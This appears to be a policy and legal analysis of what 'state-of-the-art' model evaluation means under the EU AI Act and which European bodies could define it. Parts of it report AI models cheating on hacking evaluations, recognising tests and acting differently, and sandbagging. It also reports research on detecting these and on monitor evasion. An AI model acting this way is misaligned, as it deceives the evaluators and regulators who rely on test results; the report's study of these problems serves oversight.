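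Other benchmarks have taken its place, and they are probably the nearest thing AI evaluation has to generally accepted rules. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests a basket of benchmarks for deciding which models belong in the AI Act's highest category. One criterion is that a benchmark should be "generally accepted", and the paper suggests checking whether more than 100 papers cite it or whether companies use it to compare their own models. This criterion is close to the test for the lowest level of the scale. The paper also recommends updating the basket every six months, far more often than standards bodies revise their standards.

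A popular benchmark can be good enough for sorting models into categories. Judging how dangerous a model is is harder, because a model that correctly answers questions about hacking may still be unable to break into a network.

### Agent task suites

An agent is a model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own. To test agents, AISI built two simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for them to attack. The attack on a corporate network takes 32 steps, and the attack on an industrial control system takes seven. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose as the models got more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

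By May 2026, the ranges were already becoming too easy. AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

Simpler hacking challenges may also be nearly exhausted, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues. They think useful tests will now need defenders who notice the attack and respond. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend partly on the defenders' skill, which makes it harder to compare models tested at different times.

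Agents can also cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A score can therefore overstate a model's ability as well as understate it, and someone has to check the records of what the agent did.

Giving agents long, realistic tasks is part of the state of the art, although any particular set of tasks soon becomes outdated. In late 2026, a provider that relied on a suite of tasks earlier models had already completed would learn little about how much more its new model could do.

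### Controlled trials of human uplift

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public laboratory trial of its kind. Four of the 77 participants with access to language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference in this main result was not significant. The models did seem to help people get further through the tasks. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

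The main result is less reassuring than it sounds because only nine people finished. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI access ran from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate, so even a careful and expensive trial can leave the most important question unanswered.

In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A provider that ran only this kind of study would report a large uplift, while one that ran only the laboratory trial would report no detectable uplift. The two studies measured different skills, so their results do not contradict each other. For a danger that depends on laboratory work, the laboratory trial is more relevant.

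Few evaluators have run a randomised trial, and most earlier hands-on studies were short or had no more than ten participants. But the companies know the method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an assessment in which novices attempt a simulated weapons task with and without a model. Researchers in other fields have also used randomised trials for decades, so their rarity among AI companies should not exclude them from the state of the art.

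It is less clear that a provider must run such a trial for every model. The laboratory work took about twice the minimum time the Code suggests for most evaluations. The results came out half a year later, when newer models were available. A provider could reasonably run these trials occasionally and use cheaper tests in between to check whether a new model is much more capable than the one in the last trial.

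### Elicitation

The clearest evidence that one method is better than another comes from tests with different token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in hours of a skilled person's time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the best models, the estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

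A difference of this size could change how a company has to treat its model. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a template for the safety frameworks that the Code requires, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). One of its risk tiers starts when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. If the tasks are comparable, a model that succeeds 80% of the time on 14-hour tasks is well above that threshold. Tested with the smaller budget, the same model might appear to be below it, and the provider might not apply that tier's safeguards.

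A provider can easily add compute by letting its own model run for longer, but it is harder to know when to stop. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further improvement takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets the model solve harder tasks. More compute does not help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

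Fine-tuning means training the model further, either to improve it at the tested task or to stop it refusing. Providers can do this with their own models, but outsiders usually need the provider's cooperation unless the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. This is probably one reason there is less public evidence about how much fine-tuning reveals.

Companies also tend to describe their elicitation in general terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 75% for showing that its elicitation would match what attackers could do. The framework named fine-tuning and other techniques and linked the effort to attackers' resources, but it did not specify what resources it assumed attackers would have, so an official reading it could not have worked out how many tokens the company should use.

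### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to a model's behaviour if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. It might behave better than it would with real users, or underperform on tests of abilities that could delay its release.

Many models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models the newest scored highest.

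These numbers depend on how they were measured. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes worked little better than chance on another, and the results varied partly with which model had produced the records. Li and colleagues correct for both problems. They also warn that a model's ability to recognise a test is different from its tendency to think about being tested and act on it, and they call the measurement of that tendency "nascent".

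The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo*, a November 2026 benchmark of models that control simulated robots, examined dangerous episodes in which the model's reasoning was visible and found signs that the model suspected a test in 19% of the simplest episodes and 6% of the longer ones. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Yet *SayDo* concludes that suspicion did not systematically affect the results, and in one case a model suspected a test and carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

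Catching deliberate underperformance is harder still. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams inside AISI. One team prepared five models, some of which would underperform in certain conditions. The other team tried several kinds of detection methods but could not reliably tell which models were underperforming. The models were built for the exercise, so a real case might be easier or harder to catch.

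Scientific findings therefore show a need for a check that engineers cannot yet build, one that would prove a model is showing its full abilities. Under the state of the art, a provider only has to use the best checks that exist and be honest about their limits. Providers can already measure whether a model can recognise a test, using the tools that Li and colleagues have published. But a good result would not prove that the model was showing its full abilities.

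### What eight developers report

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared what eight developers had published about elicitation with the requirements in Appendix 3.2 of the Code.

| Developer and model | Elicitation methods reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits, repeated attempts, scaffolding, tools, improved prompts, versions without refusals |
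| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Repeated attempts, tools, scaffolding, prompting, versions without refusals |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Repeated attempts, different time limits, scaffolding, tools, improved prompts |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned |

The three developers that reported anything all gave their models tools, scaffolding, better prompts and several attempts, but the details differed. Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests, while OpenAI reported results for 12. For some of its techniques, OpenAI did not say which evaluations it had used them in, so readers could not check whether it had applied them where they mattered most.

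The other five may have done more than they published. The Code requires signatories to explain their elicitation to the AI Office, not to the public, and most of the five had not signed it. Some of the models, including Llama 4, were on the market before the Act's duties began. The comparison therefore shows what developers disclosed and is only indirect evidence of what they did. But if three developers in eight is the best public count, nobody can show that most developers do thorough elicitation, so it belongs at the middle level of the scale, not the lowest.

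Even specialists hesitate to call their own work state of the art. METR's template, based mainly on the Code, includes a commitment to state-of-the-art elicitation, but METR writes of the template, "We do not believe it is state-of-the-art". This may be partly ordinary caution, since the document is a draft with gaps for companies to fill in. Still, a company could complete every section without any assurance from METR that it had reached the level the Code requires.

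### The dispute over perplexity

Late in 2026, two leading developers disagreed publicly about how to measure a model's general ability. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

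*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November. They wanted developers to agree on limits to AI capability and to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

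Perplexity has advantages for this purpose because it is measured on a continuous scale and, unlike MMLU, does not run out of difficult questions.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results, such as solving science problems or writing working code.

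*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind the objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Such a limit could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Kaplan would rather combine a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

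A developer could also manipulate its model's perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical, highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but probably not every subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as one measure among several, because a flawed standard could slow development and others could improve the standard later.

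The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and had himself listed advances outside the first stage of training as a difficulty. They were also discussing when to slow AI development, not how to comply with Article 55. A provider could not use a perplexity score to comply with it, because the score does not show whether a model can help someone attack a power station.

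The dispute is still relevant to the legal standard, because these are two of the companies whose expertise a court would want to rely on, and they disagree on which number best represents how capable a model is. They also calculate loss on different data and in different units, so the published figures don't show whose model predicts text better. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* argues more broadly that there is no rigorous and widely accepted way to define abilities such as reasoning, even in people.

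### When only one laboratory has the method

The state of the art covers only available methods, but neither the Act nor the Code explains when an evaluation method is available. Suppose a chain of cold stores builds a sensor that detects leaks within one second and refuses to sell it. A rival can't install the sensor, so an authority could hardly refuse the rival a permit for not having it. An AI developer's unpublished test is much like that sensor. The European Court of Justice took a similar view in product liability, holding that knowledge counts only if it was accessible.

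Developers keep a lot of information private. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world "can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs", and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a transparency index on which AI developers' average score fell from 58 to 40 over two editions.

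Secrecy comes in degrees, and the legal result should differ accordingly:

| What others know | Is the method available? |
|---|---|
| The procedure and the software are public | Yes |
| The procedure is public, but only a provider can apply it to its own model | Yes, to each provider |
| A developer has published its results but not how it got them | Probably not, unless others can work out the method |
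| Nobody outside the developer knows that the method exists | Not to anyone else |

Fine-tuning a closed model falls under the second row. Outsiders may be unable to do it, but that does not excuse the provider from doing it.

If the state of the art is objective, as Schmitz argues, the secret test in the last row is not part of it for anyone, even the developer that owns it. That developer could use a weaker public test and still comply, which would be strange if the secret test had already shown that the model was dangerous. The provider would still have to assess and reduce the risk under Article 55(1)(b), and could hardly do so properly while ignoring what it knew. Treating a method as available to whoever has it would be simpler, but the most inventive company would then have the strictest duty, and its competitors could benefit from doing less research.

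The AI Office may also know about methods that most companies do not. Officials can learn from signatories' confidential reports that company A has a much better test than company B. If they fined company B for not using that test, they would be enforcing a standard that company B had no way of knowing. If they told company B about the test, they might reveal company A's trade secrets.

Some secrecy is justified. Detailed tasks about biological weapons could help the wrong people, and if test questions become public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest keeping some benchmarks private to prevent such training. But the test procedure is more useful for the legal standard than the questions are, and a developer can usually publish it without them. It can report, for example, how many attempts it allowed and how it chose the token budget.

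The standard's effect on companies' incentives to publish their tests is uncertain. A company that publishes a better test may force its competitors to adopt it, which is a reason to publish. But if all the leading companies kept their best tests secret, the state of the art would consist of the tests outsiders had developed, and the companies could easily meet it.

### How far an objective standard could reach

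There is a good case that a leading practice exists and could be written down today. Under it, evaluators test the model at several token budgets and report the score at each. They give the model tools, good scaffolding and repeated attempts, use a version that does not refuse, and choose tasks that resemble the attack they are worried about. They also read the records for signs that the model cheated or suspected it was being tested. Most of these practices appear in AISI's work and in the documents of at least two leading developers. The government institutes that test AI have also started to describe best practice together, most recently at a meeting in Seoul that AISI reported in July 2026.

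But a list like this leaves out most of what a company would want to know, such as how large the largest budget must be or when a laboratory trial is necessary. The answers change within months, and a few companies have much of the evidence and must also comply with the standard. The editors of the Joint Research Centre's studies, who worked closely with the AI Office, wrote in 2025 that these were complex issues on which "a clear scientific consensus has yet to be established".

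Both views are partly right, because methods are much easier to compare for some purposes than for others. In a test of ability, success is strong evidence that the model has the ability. If method B gets a model to break into a network and method A does not, and the model did not cheat, then method B is better at finding that ability, whatever most experts think. A judge could understand this comparison, and anyone with access to the model could repeat it. AISI's results with larger budgets are an example.

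Tests of how a model tends to behave have no such yardstick. If a model behaves well in one test and badly in another, either test might better predict how it will behave with real users. Evaluators could compare the tests with records of real use, but serious misbehaviour may be rare in those records, and the developer usually controls them.

An objective standard is therefore realistic for dangerous abilities such as hacking, at least for rejecting weak tests. If a provider stopped at one million tokens while its model's score was still rising, an official can see that the test was too weak without knowing the ideal token budget. Choosing between two serious evaluations is harder. For deliberate underperformance, an official could currently only ask whether the provider had tried the existing checks.

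## Which European bodies can say what the state of the art is?

No European body has yet specified, with legal effect, how a provider must evaluate its models to comply with Article 55, but several have some power to do so. The European Commission takes part in nearly all of the procedures for doing this, sometimes under the name of the AI Office. The two are legally the same because Article 3 of the AI Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

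### Harmonised standards

Under Article 40, a model that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Article 55 duties the standard covers. For AI, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request. The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The European Commission explains that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose a standard required evaluators to keep doubling the token budget until the model's score stopped rising. If a provider did this, the AI Office would have to show that the evaluation was inadequate, and the provider would not have to argue that no better method was available. The presumption would cover only what the standard covers, so a standard on hacking tests would not help a provider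 defend its tests for biological weapons.

This protection could become a problem if the standard went out of date. Hacking tests can lose their value within months, but the presumption lasts as long as the standard's reference stays in the Official Journal. Until it is removed, a provider could run an outdated test and leave the AI Office to prove that the test no longer reflected the state of the art.

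No European standard for evaluating general-purpose models exists yet, and work on one has apparently not begun. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The evaluation of general-purpose models is not among them, and the Commission confirms that the standards now being prepared are for high-risk systems.

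The timing partly explains this. The Commission adopted its formal request in May 2023, according to a brief by the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. Legislators had not yet agreed on the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The high-risk standards have since fallen behind schedule, artificialintelligenceact.eu reports, and the Commission expected the first ones only in 2026. At that pace, a standard on model evaluation requested today would arrive around 2030.

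The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk systems, and one of its recitals gives the late standards as one reason. Providers of general-purpose models received no postponement, although they have no standard either.

Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", but for general-purpose models it adds "as applicable", which leaves the Commission room to wait. The Digital Omnibus inserted a paragraph about standards for high-risk systems, and Osborne Clarke found it unclear whether this replaced the original text. The official version on EUR-Lex says the new paragraph "is added", so the original duty to request standards presumably remains.

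A standard would also affect the Code of Practice, because Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published. The Act does not specify what happens if the standard covers only part of the duty. A standard that covered only hacking tests could conceivably leave providers without an officially recognised way to show that their other tests were good enough.

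### What a standard would leave open

Even a finished standard might leave the hardest questions unanswered. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the Act's requirement that high-risk systems have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Its example is a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well across the whole population. To choose a better measure, the developer has to decide how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to alarm a healthy person.

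They identify four such choices: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and what score is good enough. They expect the planned accuracy standard to tell companies how to select and document their measures, but to leave the value judgments to providers and ultimately to enforcement agencies. Standards committees usually avoid such judgments, and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

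The argument applies only partly to Article 55. Article 55(1)(a) sets no pass mark, so a standard on model evaluation would not need to set one either.

It is still difficult to choose a measure. AISI's estimates for hacking tasks use an 80% success rate, while METR's template uses 50%, so the same model looks less capable by AISI's measure. METR's measure seems more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, and AISI's when the attacker will get only one chance. A standard could require evaluators to report both figures, but someone would still have to decide which one should trigger stricter safeguards.

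### Common specifications

If the standards bodies do not deliver the standards, Article 41 allows the Commission to write the technical rules itself by adopting common specifications. These create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but they are harder to depart from, because a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

The Commission must request a harmonised standard before it can use this option. It may proceed if the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that does not comply with the request or does too little to address concerns about fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and no prospect of one within a reasonable time. The Commission must then consult the Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, and put its draft to a committee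 of member states.

Under Article 41, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged, the Commission cannot yet adopt common specifications on model evaluation because it has not requested a standard on the subject. It could request one with a short deadline and adopt common specifications if CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, but this would probably take more than a year.

Common specifications would suit a fast-moving field better than harmonised standards, because the Commission could revise them without a new consensus among the standards bodies. But the Commission would need the expertise to write them, and would be setting the test its own officials enforce.

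### The Code and the rules that could replace it

Until the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026, Article 56 also let the Commission use an implementing act, a binding measure on how to apply a law, to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" in the EU. The Act never defined "general validity". On one reading, every company would have had to use the Code to demonstrate compliance, whether or not it had signed.

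The Omnibus removed the power to approve codes of practice by implementing act. According to its recitals, codes have so little legal effect that approving them this way is not strictly necessary. This reasoning is slightly odd, since an implementing act could have given the Code general validity, which might have increased its effect.

Now the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, but the recital explains that providers can rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2), which is about companies' representatives in the EU, and presumably means Article 55(2).)

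The Commission still has a stronger power under Article 56(9). If nobody could finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could adopt "common rules" for the duties in Articles 53 and 55. These rules would bind every provider and could, for example, prescribe how to choose a token budget. This is the Commission's most direct way to regulate test methods.

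The experts finished the Code in July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board found it adequate just before the deadline, so the Commission cannot use this power at present. It might be able to later, because Article 56 requires it to keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives, and a finding that the Code no longer did so would arguably be enough. But one can also read the August 2025 deadline as applying to both conditions, in which case the power has lapsed. Providers still have some reason to keep the Code credible, since the Commission might otherwise write the rules itself.

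The Commission also has two narrower powers to make binding rules. Under Article 53(6), it can change what providers must document about their models, including how they test them. It could require them to record the token budget and the number of attempts in every evaluation. This would make weak tests easier to spot, though it would not force anyone to run better ones. Under Article 51(3), it can add benchmarks for deciding which models pose systemic risk. Those benchmarks would determine which companies have to comply with Article 55, but not how.

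### Guidelines and workshops

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the Act. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission must follow them unless it has a good reason not to, because companies are entitled to equal treatment and to rely on what it has published. If guidelines described a certain elicitation procedure as sufficient, the Commission could hardly fine a provider for using it. Its 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models mainly explain which models and companies the Act's duties cover, and do not specify how to test a model.

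The Commission also publishes reports on how to interpret the Code. One of them, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), covers Commitment 8, on who within a company should manage systemic risk. It analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist. A similar report on the promise to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" would not bind anyone, but providers would probably read it closely.

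The AI Office has begun to collect expert views on one part of the subject. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited proposals for an online workshop in January 2027 on the "current state of the art" in embedded evaluations. In these evaluations, independent evaluators work with a provider for an extended period and have much the same access to models, systems, staff and documents as the provider's employees.

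The workshop questions include what qualifications these evaluators need, what they may publish, and who could grade them, possibly the AI Office itself. The AI Office will combine the proposals into one document for participants to discuss, which is a sensible way to find out what experts agree on. But the questions mostly concern who gets access and on what terms, and a provider could settle all of them and still choose a poor test.

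### The AI Office's capacity

To say which tests are best, a supervisor needs people who can run them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, presumably the same group as the AI safety team of 38 that Soares described.

The Digital Omnibus added a sentence to Article 64 requiring "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but it specifies no amount and leaves the budget to the usual procedure. The same law also increased the office's workload by making it, with some exceptions, the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

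Providers hold much of the evidence about evaluation methods. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the office is enforcing definitions that depend partly on providers' own criteria. For example, providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

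The criticism is a little too strong when applied to companies that have signed the Code, because they must justify their choice of method if the AI Office asks. But their answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare or challenge them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the office asks every provider about evaluation methods, it could eventually have a better overview of current practice than anyone else.

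The AI Office also has to check providers' answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including their evaluation results. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. With fewer than 40 people, the AI Office can probably repeat a few important tests but not routinely check every provider's work.

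### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel is best suited to describing the state of the art, though it can't make its view binding. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 under Article 68. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) lists the panel's tasks, which include helping to develop tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations under Article 92.

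The European Commission lists the members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the Joint Research Centre's benchmark proposal. Most members work in academia, and the others come from independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* bars the panel's members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. This protects the panel from a conflict of interest that many experts in the field have, but it also excludes the people who run the largest companies' tests.

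The panel can partly make up for this by asking the Commission to obtain information from a provider. At least a third of the members must authorise the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. Only the expert leading the task and the other contributors, of whom there are usually two, may see the documents. The full panel might therefore have to judge a provider's methods from what three members report.

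The panel's strongest formal power is the qualified alert under Article 90. A majority of members can alert the AI Office if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. Once the alert is complete, the office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request other measures. An alert has to be about the model, so the panel could not send one merely because a provider's tests were outdated.

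The rules on the panel's own work may prove more useful. Members can take up a task on their own initiative, and the secretariat must publish their opinions unless that would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. The panel could therefore publish a regular opinion on which evaluation methods are the most effective and which are no longer good enough. Providers and judges could ignore it, but they would need a good argument against 60 independent experts. (The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, which may discourage them from volunteering.)

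So far, the panel has worked mainly on urgent matters. After a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about AI models escaping human control, it contributed questions about recent incidents for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November the members were still discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations.

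### Other advisers

The Joint Research Centre shares the panel's secretariat with the AI Office. In October 2025 the Centre published six studies by outside experts on general-purpose models, most of them about classifying models. One examines the role of safety benchmarks in evaluating systemic risks. The studies informed the Commission's guidelines, so this kind of research can influence official policy fairly quickly. But the Centre cannot set requirements for providers.

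The Advisory Forum, which Article 67 establishes, represents industry, civil society and academia. The Commission must consult it when preparing requests for standards and when drafting common specifications, the two procedures that could create a presumption of conformity. The Forum has not yet taken up model evaluation. According to Uuk, at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests, and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible topics.

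Companies that have signed the Code also discuss it with the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce. The Act does not mention the taskforce, which has no power to make rules. But the Code defines best practice as what providers accept as the best methods, so if the providers in the taskforce agreed on an elicitation method, their agreement would be good evidence that the method was best practice.

The taskforce's view would be weaker evidence of the state of the art, because its members have an interest in a low standard. The AI Office would still be foolish to ignore them, but as a precaution it could reasonably ask the Scientific Panel to review any method the taskforce favored.

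### Who can bind, presume or persuade

The table leaves out the courts, which can overrule the Commission on what the Act means.

| Body and instrument | Legal basis | Effect | Main limit for model evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, common rules | Article 56(9) | Binds all providers | Available only if the Code is inadequate, and perhaps no longer |
| Commission, changes to documentation duties | Article 53(6) | Binds all providers that must keep the documentation | Covers what they record, not how they test |
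| CEN and CENELEC, harmonised standards | Article 40 | Creates a presumption of conformity | The Commission has not requested one |
| Commission, common specifications | Article 41 | Creates a presumption of conformity; others must show equivalence | Requires a failed request for a standard |
| Commission, guidelines | Article 96 | Binds only the Commission | Current guidelines do not specify how to test |
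| Commission and AI Board, assessment of the Code | Article 56(6) | Lets signatories use the Code to demonstrate compliance | Creates no presumption of conformity |
| Scientific Panel, opinions and alerts | Articles 68 and 90 | Persuades; an alert requires a decision by the AI Office | Still planning its work on evaluations |
| Advisory Forum, advice | Article 67 | Persuades | Has not taken up the subject |
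| Joint Research Centre, studies | No power under the Act to set test methods | Persuades | Outside experts wrote the 2025 studies |
| Signatory Taskforce, discussions | None in the Act | Persuades | Its members must comply with the standard |

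## How have other fields settled the state of the art, and could AI evaluation copy them?

The EU regularly has to decide which methods are best for running steelworks, refineries and pig farms, and Germany has had to do the same for nuclear reactors. Both have long-established procedures for doing so. AI evaluation has a few young institutions and some proposals, but none of them can yet settle what the state of the art is.

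### Five tests of an authoritative source

Five questions help to judge anyone who claims to know the state of the art:

- Expertise: can its people run the methods themselves and tell a good result from a bad one?
- Independence: would a stricter or laxer standard leave their income unchanged?
- Access: can they see what the leading companies know, including what those companies have not published?
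- Speed: can they revise their view before it goes out of date? For tests of hacking ability, this means within months.
- Legal effect: does anyone have to follow their view, or at least justify departing from it?

It is hard to do well on all five. The people with the best access usually work for the companies, so they are not independent. A binding rule also takes longer to revise than an opinion, because more people have a right to be heard before it changes.

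### Best available techniques

The Industrial Emissions Directive (Directive 2010/75/EU) covers about 52,000 large installations. Each needs a permit, and the authority that issues it must base the emission limits on the "best available techniques". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012) sets out the procedure for identifying these techniques and repeats the directive's definition of each word in that phrase.

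"Techniques" include both the technology in a plant and how a company designs, runs and dismantles the plant. A technique is "available" if it exists at a scale that would let the industry adopt it under economically and technically viable conditions, and if the operator has reasonable access to it. It can be available even if no one in the EU uses it yet. The "best" techniques are those that most effectively protect the environment as a whole. *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) added human health and the climate to this definition.

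This is the middle level of the three-level scale, and the definition includes cost. Under the definition, a method that a competitor keeps secret is not available, because other companies have no reasonable access to it. The AI Act leaves this point open.

The procedure is called the Seville process after the city where a technical bureau, now named EU-BRITE, coordinates it. For each industry, the bureau works with a group of experts from member states, companies and environmental organisations. The 2012 decision gives this timetable for a typical review:

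| Step | Months from the start |
|---|---|
| The bureau assembles the working group and asks what the review should cover | 2 |
| The group meets to agree on the scope and the data it needs | 5 |
| Members submit data from plants | 11 |
| The bureau writes a draft | 15–17 |
| Members comment on it | 17–20 |
| The group meets to settle the conclusions | 20–25 |
| The bureau produces the final draft | 24–29 |

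A larger forum of states, companies and environmental groups then gives its opinion. The resulting reference document describes techniques but does not prescribe any. One chapter, the conclusions, becomes binding after a committee of member states votes on it and the Commission adopts it.

The bureau relies mostly on the plant data, and plots each plant's emissions on a chart together with the technique the plant uses. Suppose 20 glassworks emit between 40 and 300 units of dust, and the eight with a certain kind of filter all emit between 40 and 80. The conclusions could then give 40 to 80 as the range that the best available techniques achieve. Permits would have to keep every glassworks within that range, but a company could use a different filter to stay within it.

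According to EU-BRITE's *FAQs*, anyone can also ask for a template to propose a technique, but the bureau does not certify techniques, and the reference documents leave out brand names. Some working groups include associations of equipment suppliers, whose interest in strict limits offsets the operators' interest in lax ones. The TeleTrusT handbook on data security lacks this balance because most of its authors work for vendors.

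Members who disagree with a conclusion can have a "split view" recorded in the document, so a court or authority can see which conclusions the experts disputed.

### What has gone wrong in Seville

The process is slow. *Seville Process*, an article by the German industry federation BDI, puts the typical time from start to adoption at five years, well above the planned 24 to 39 months. Authorities then have four years to update the permits. At that pace, data from the first year would be about four years old when the Commission adopted the conclusions and eight years old when the last permits changed. An AI company on the same timetable today would be using evaluation methods from 2018, two years before GPT-3.

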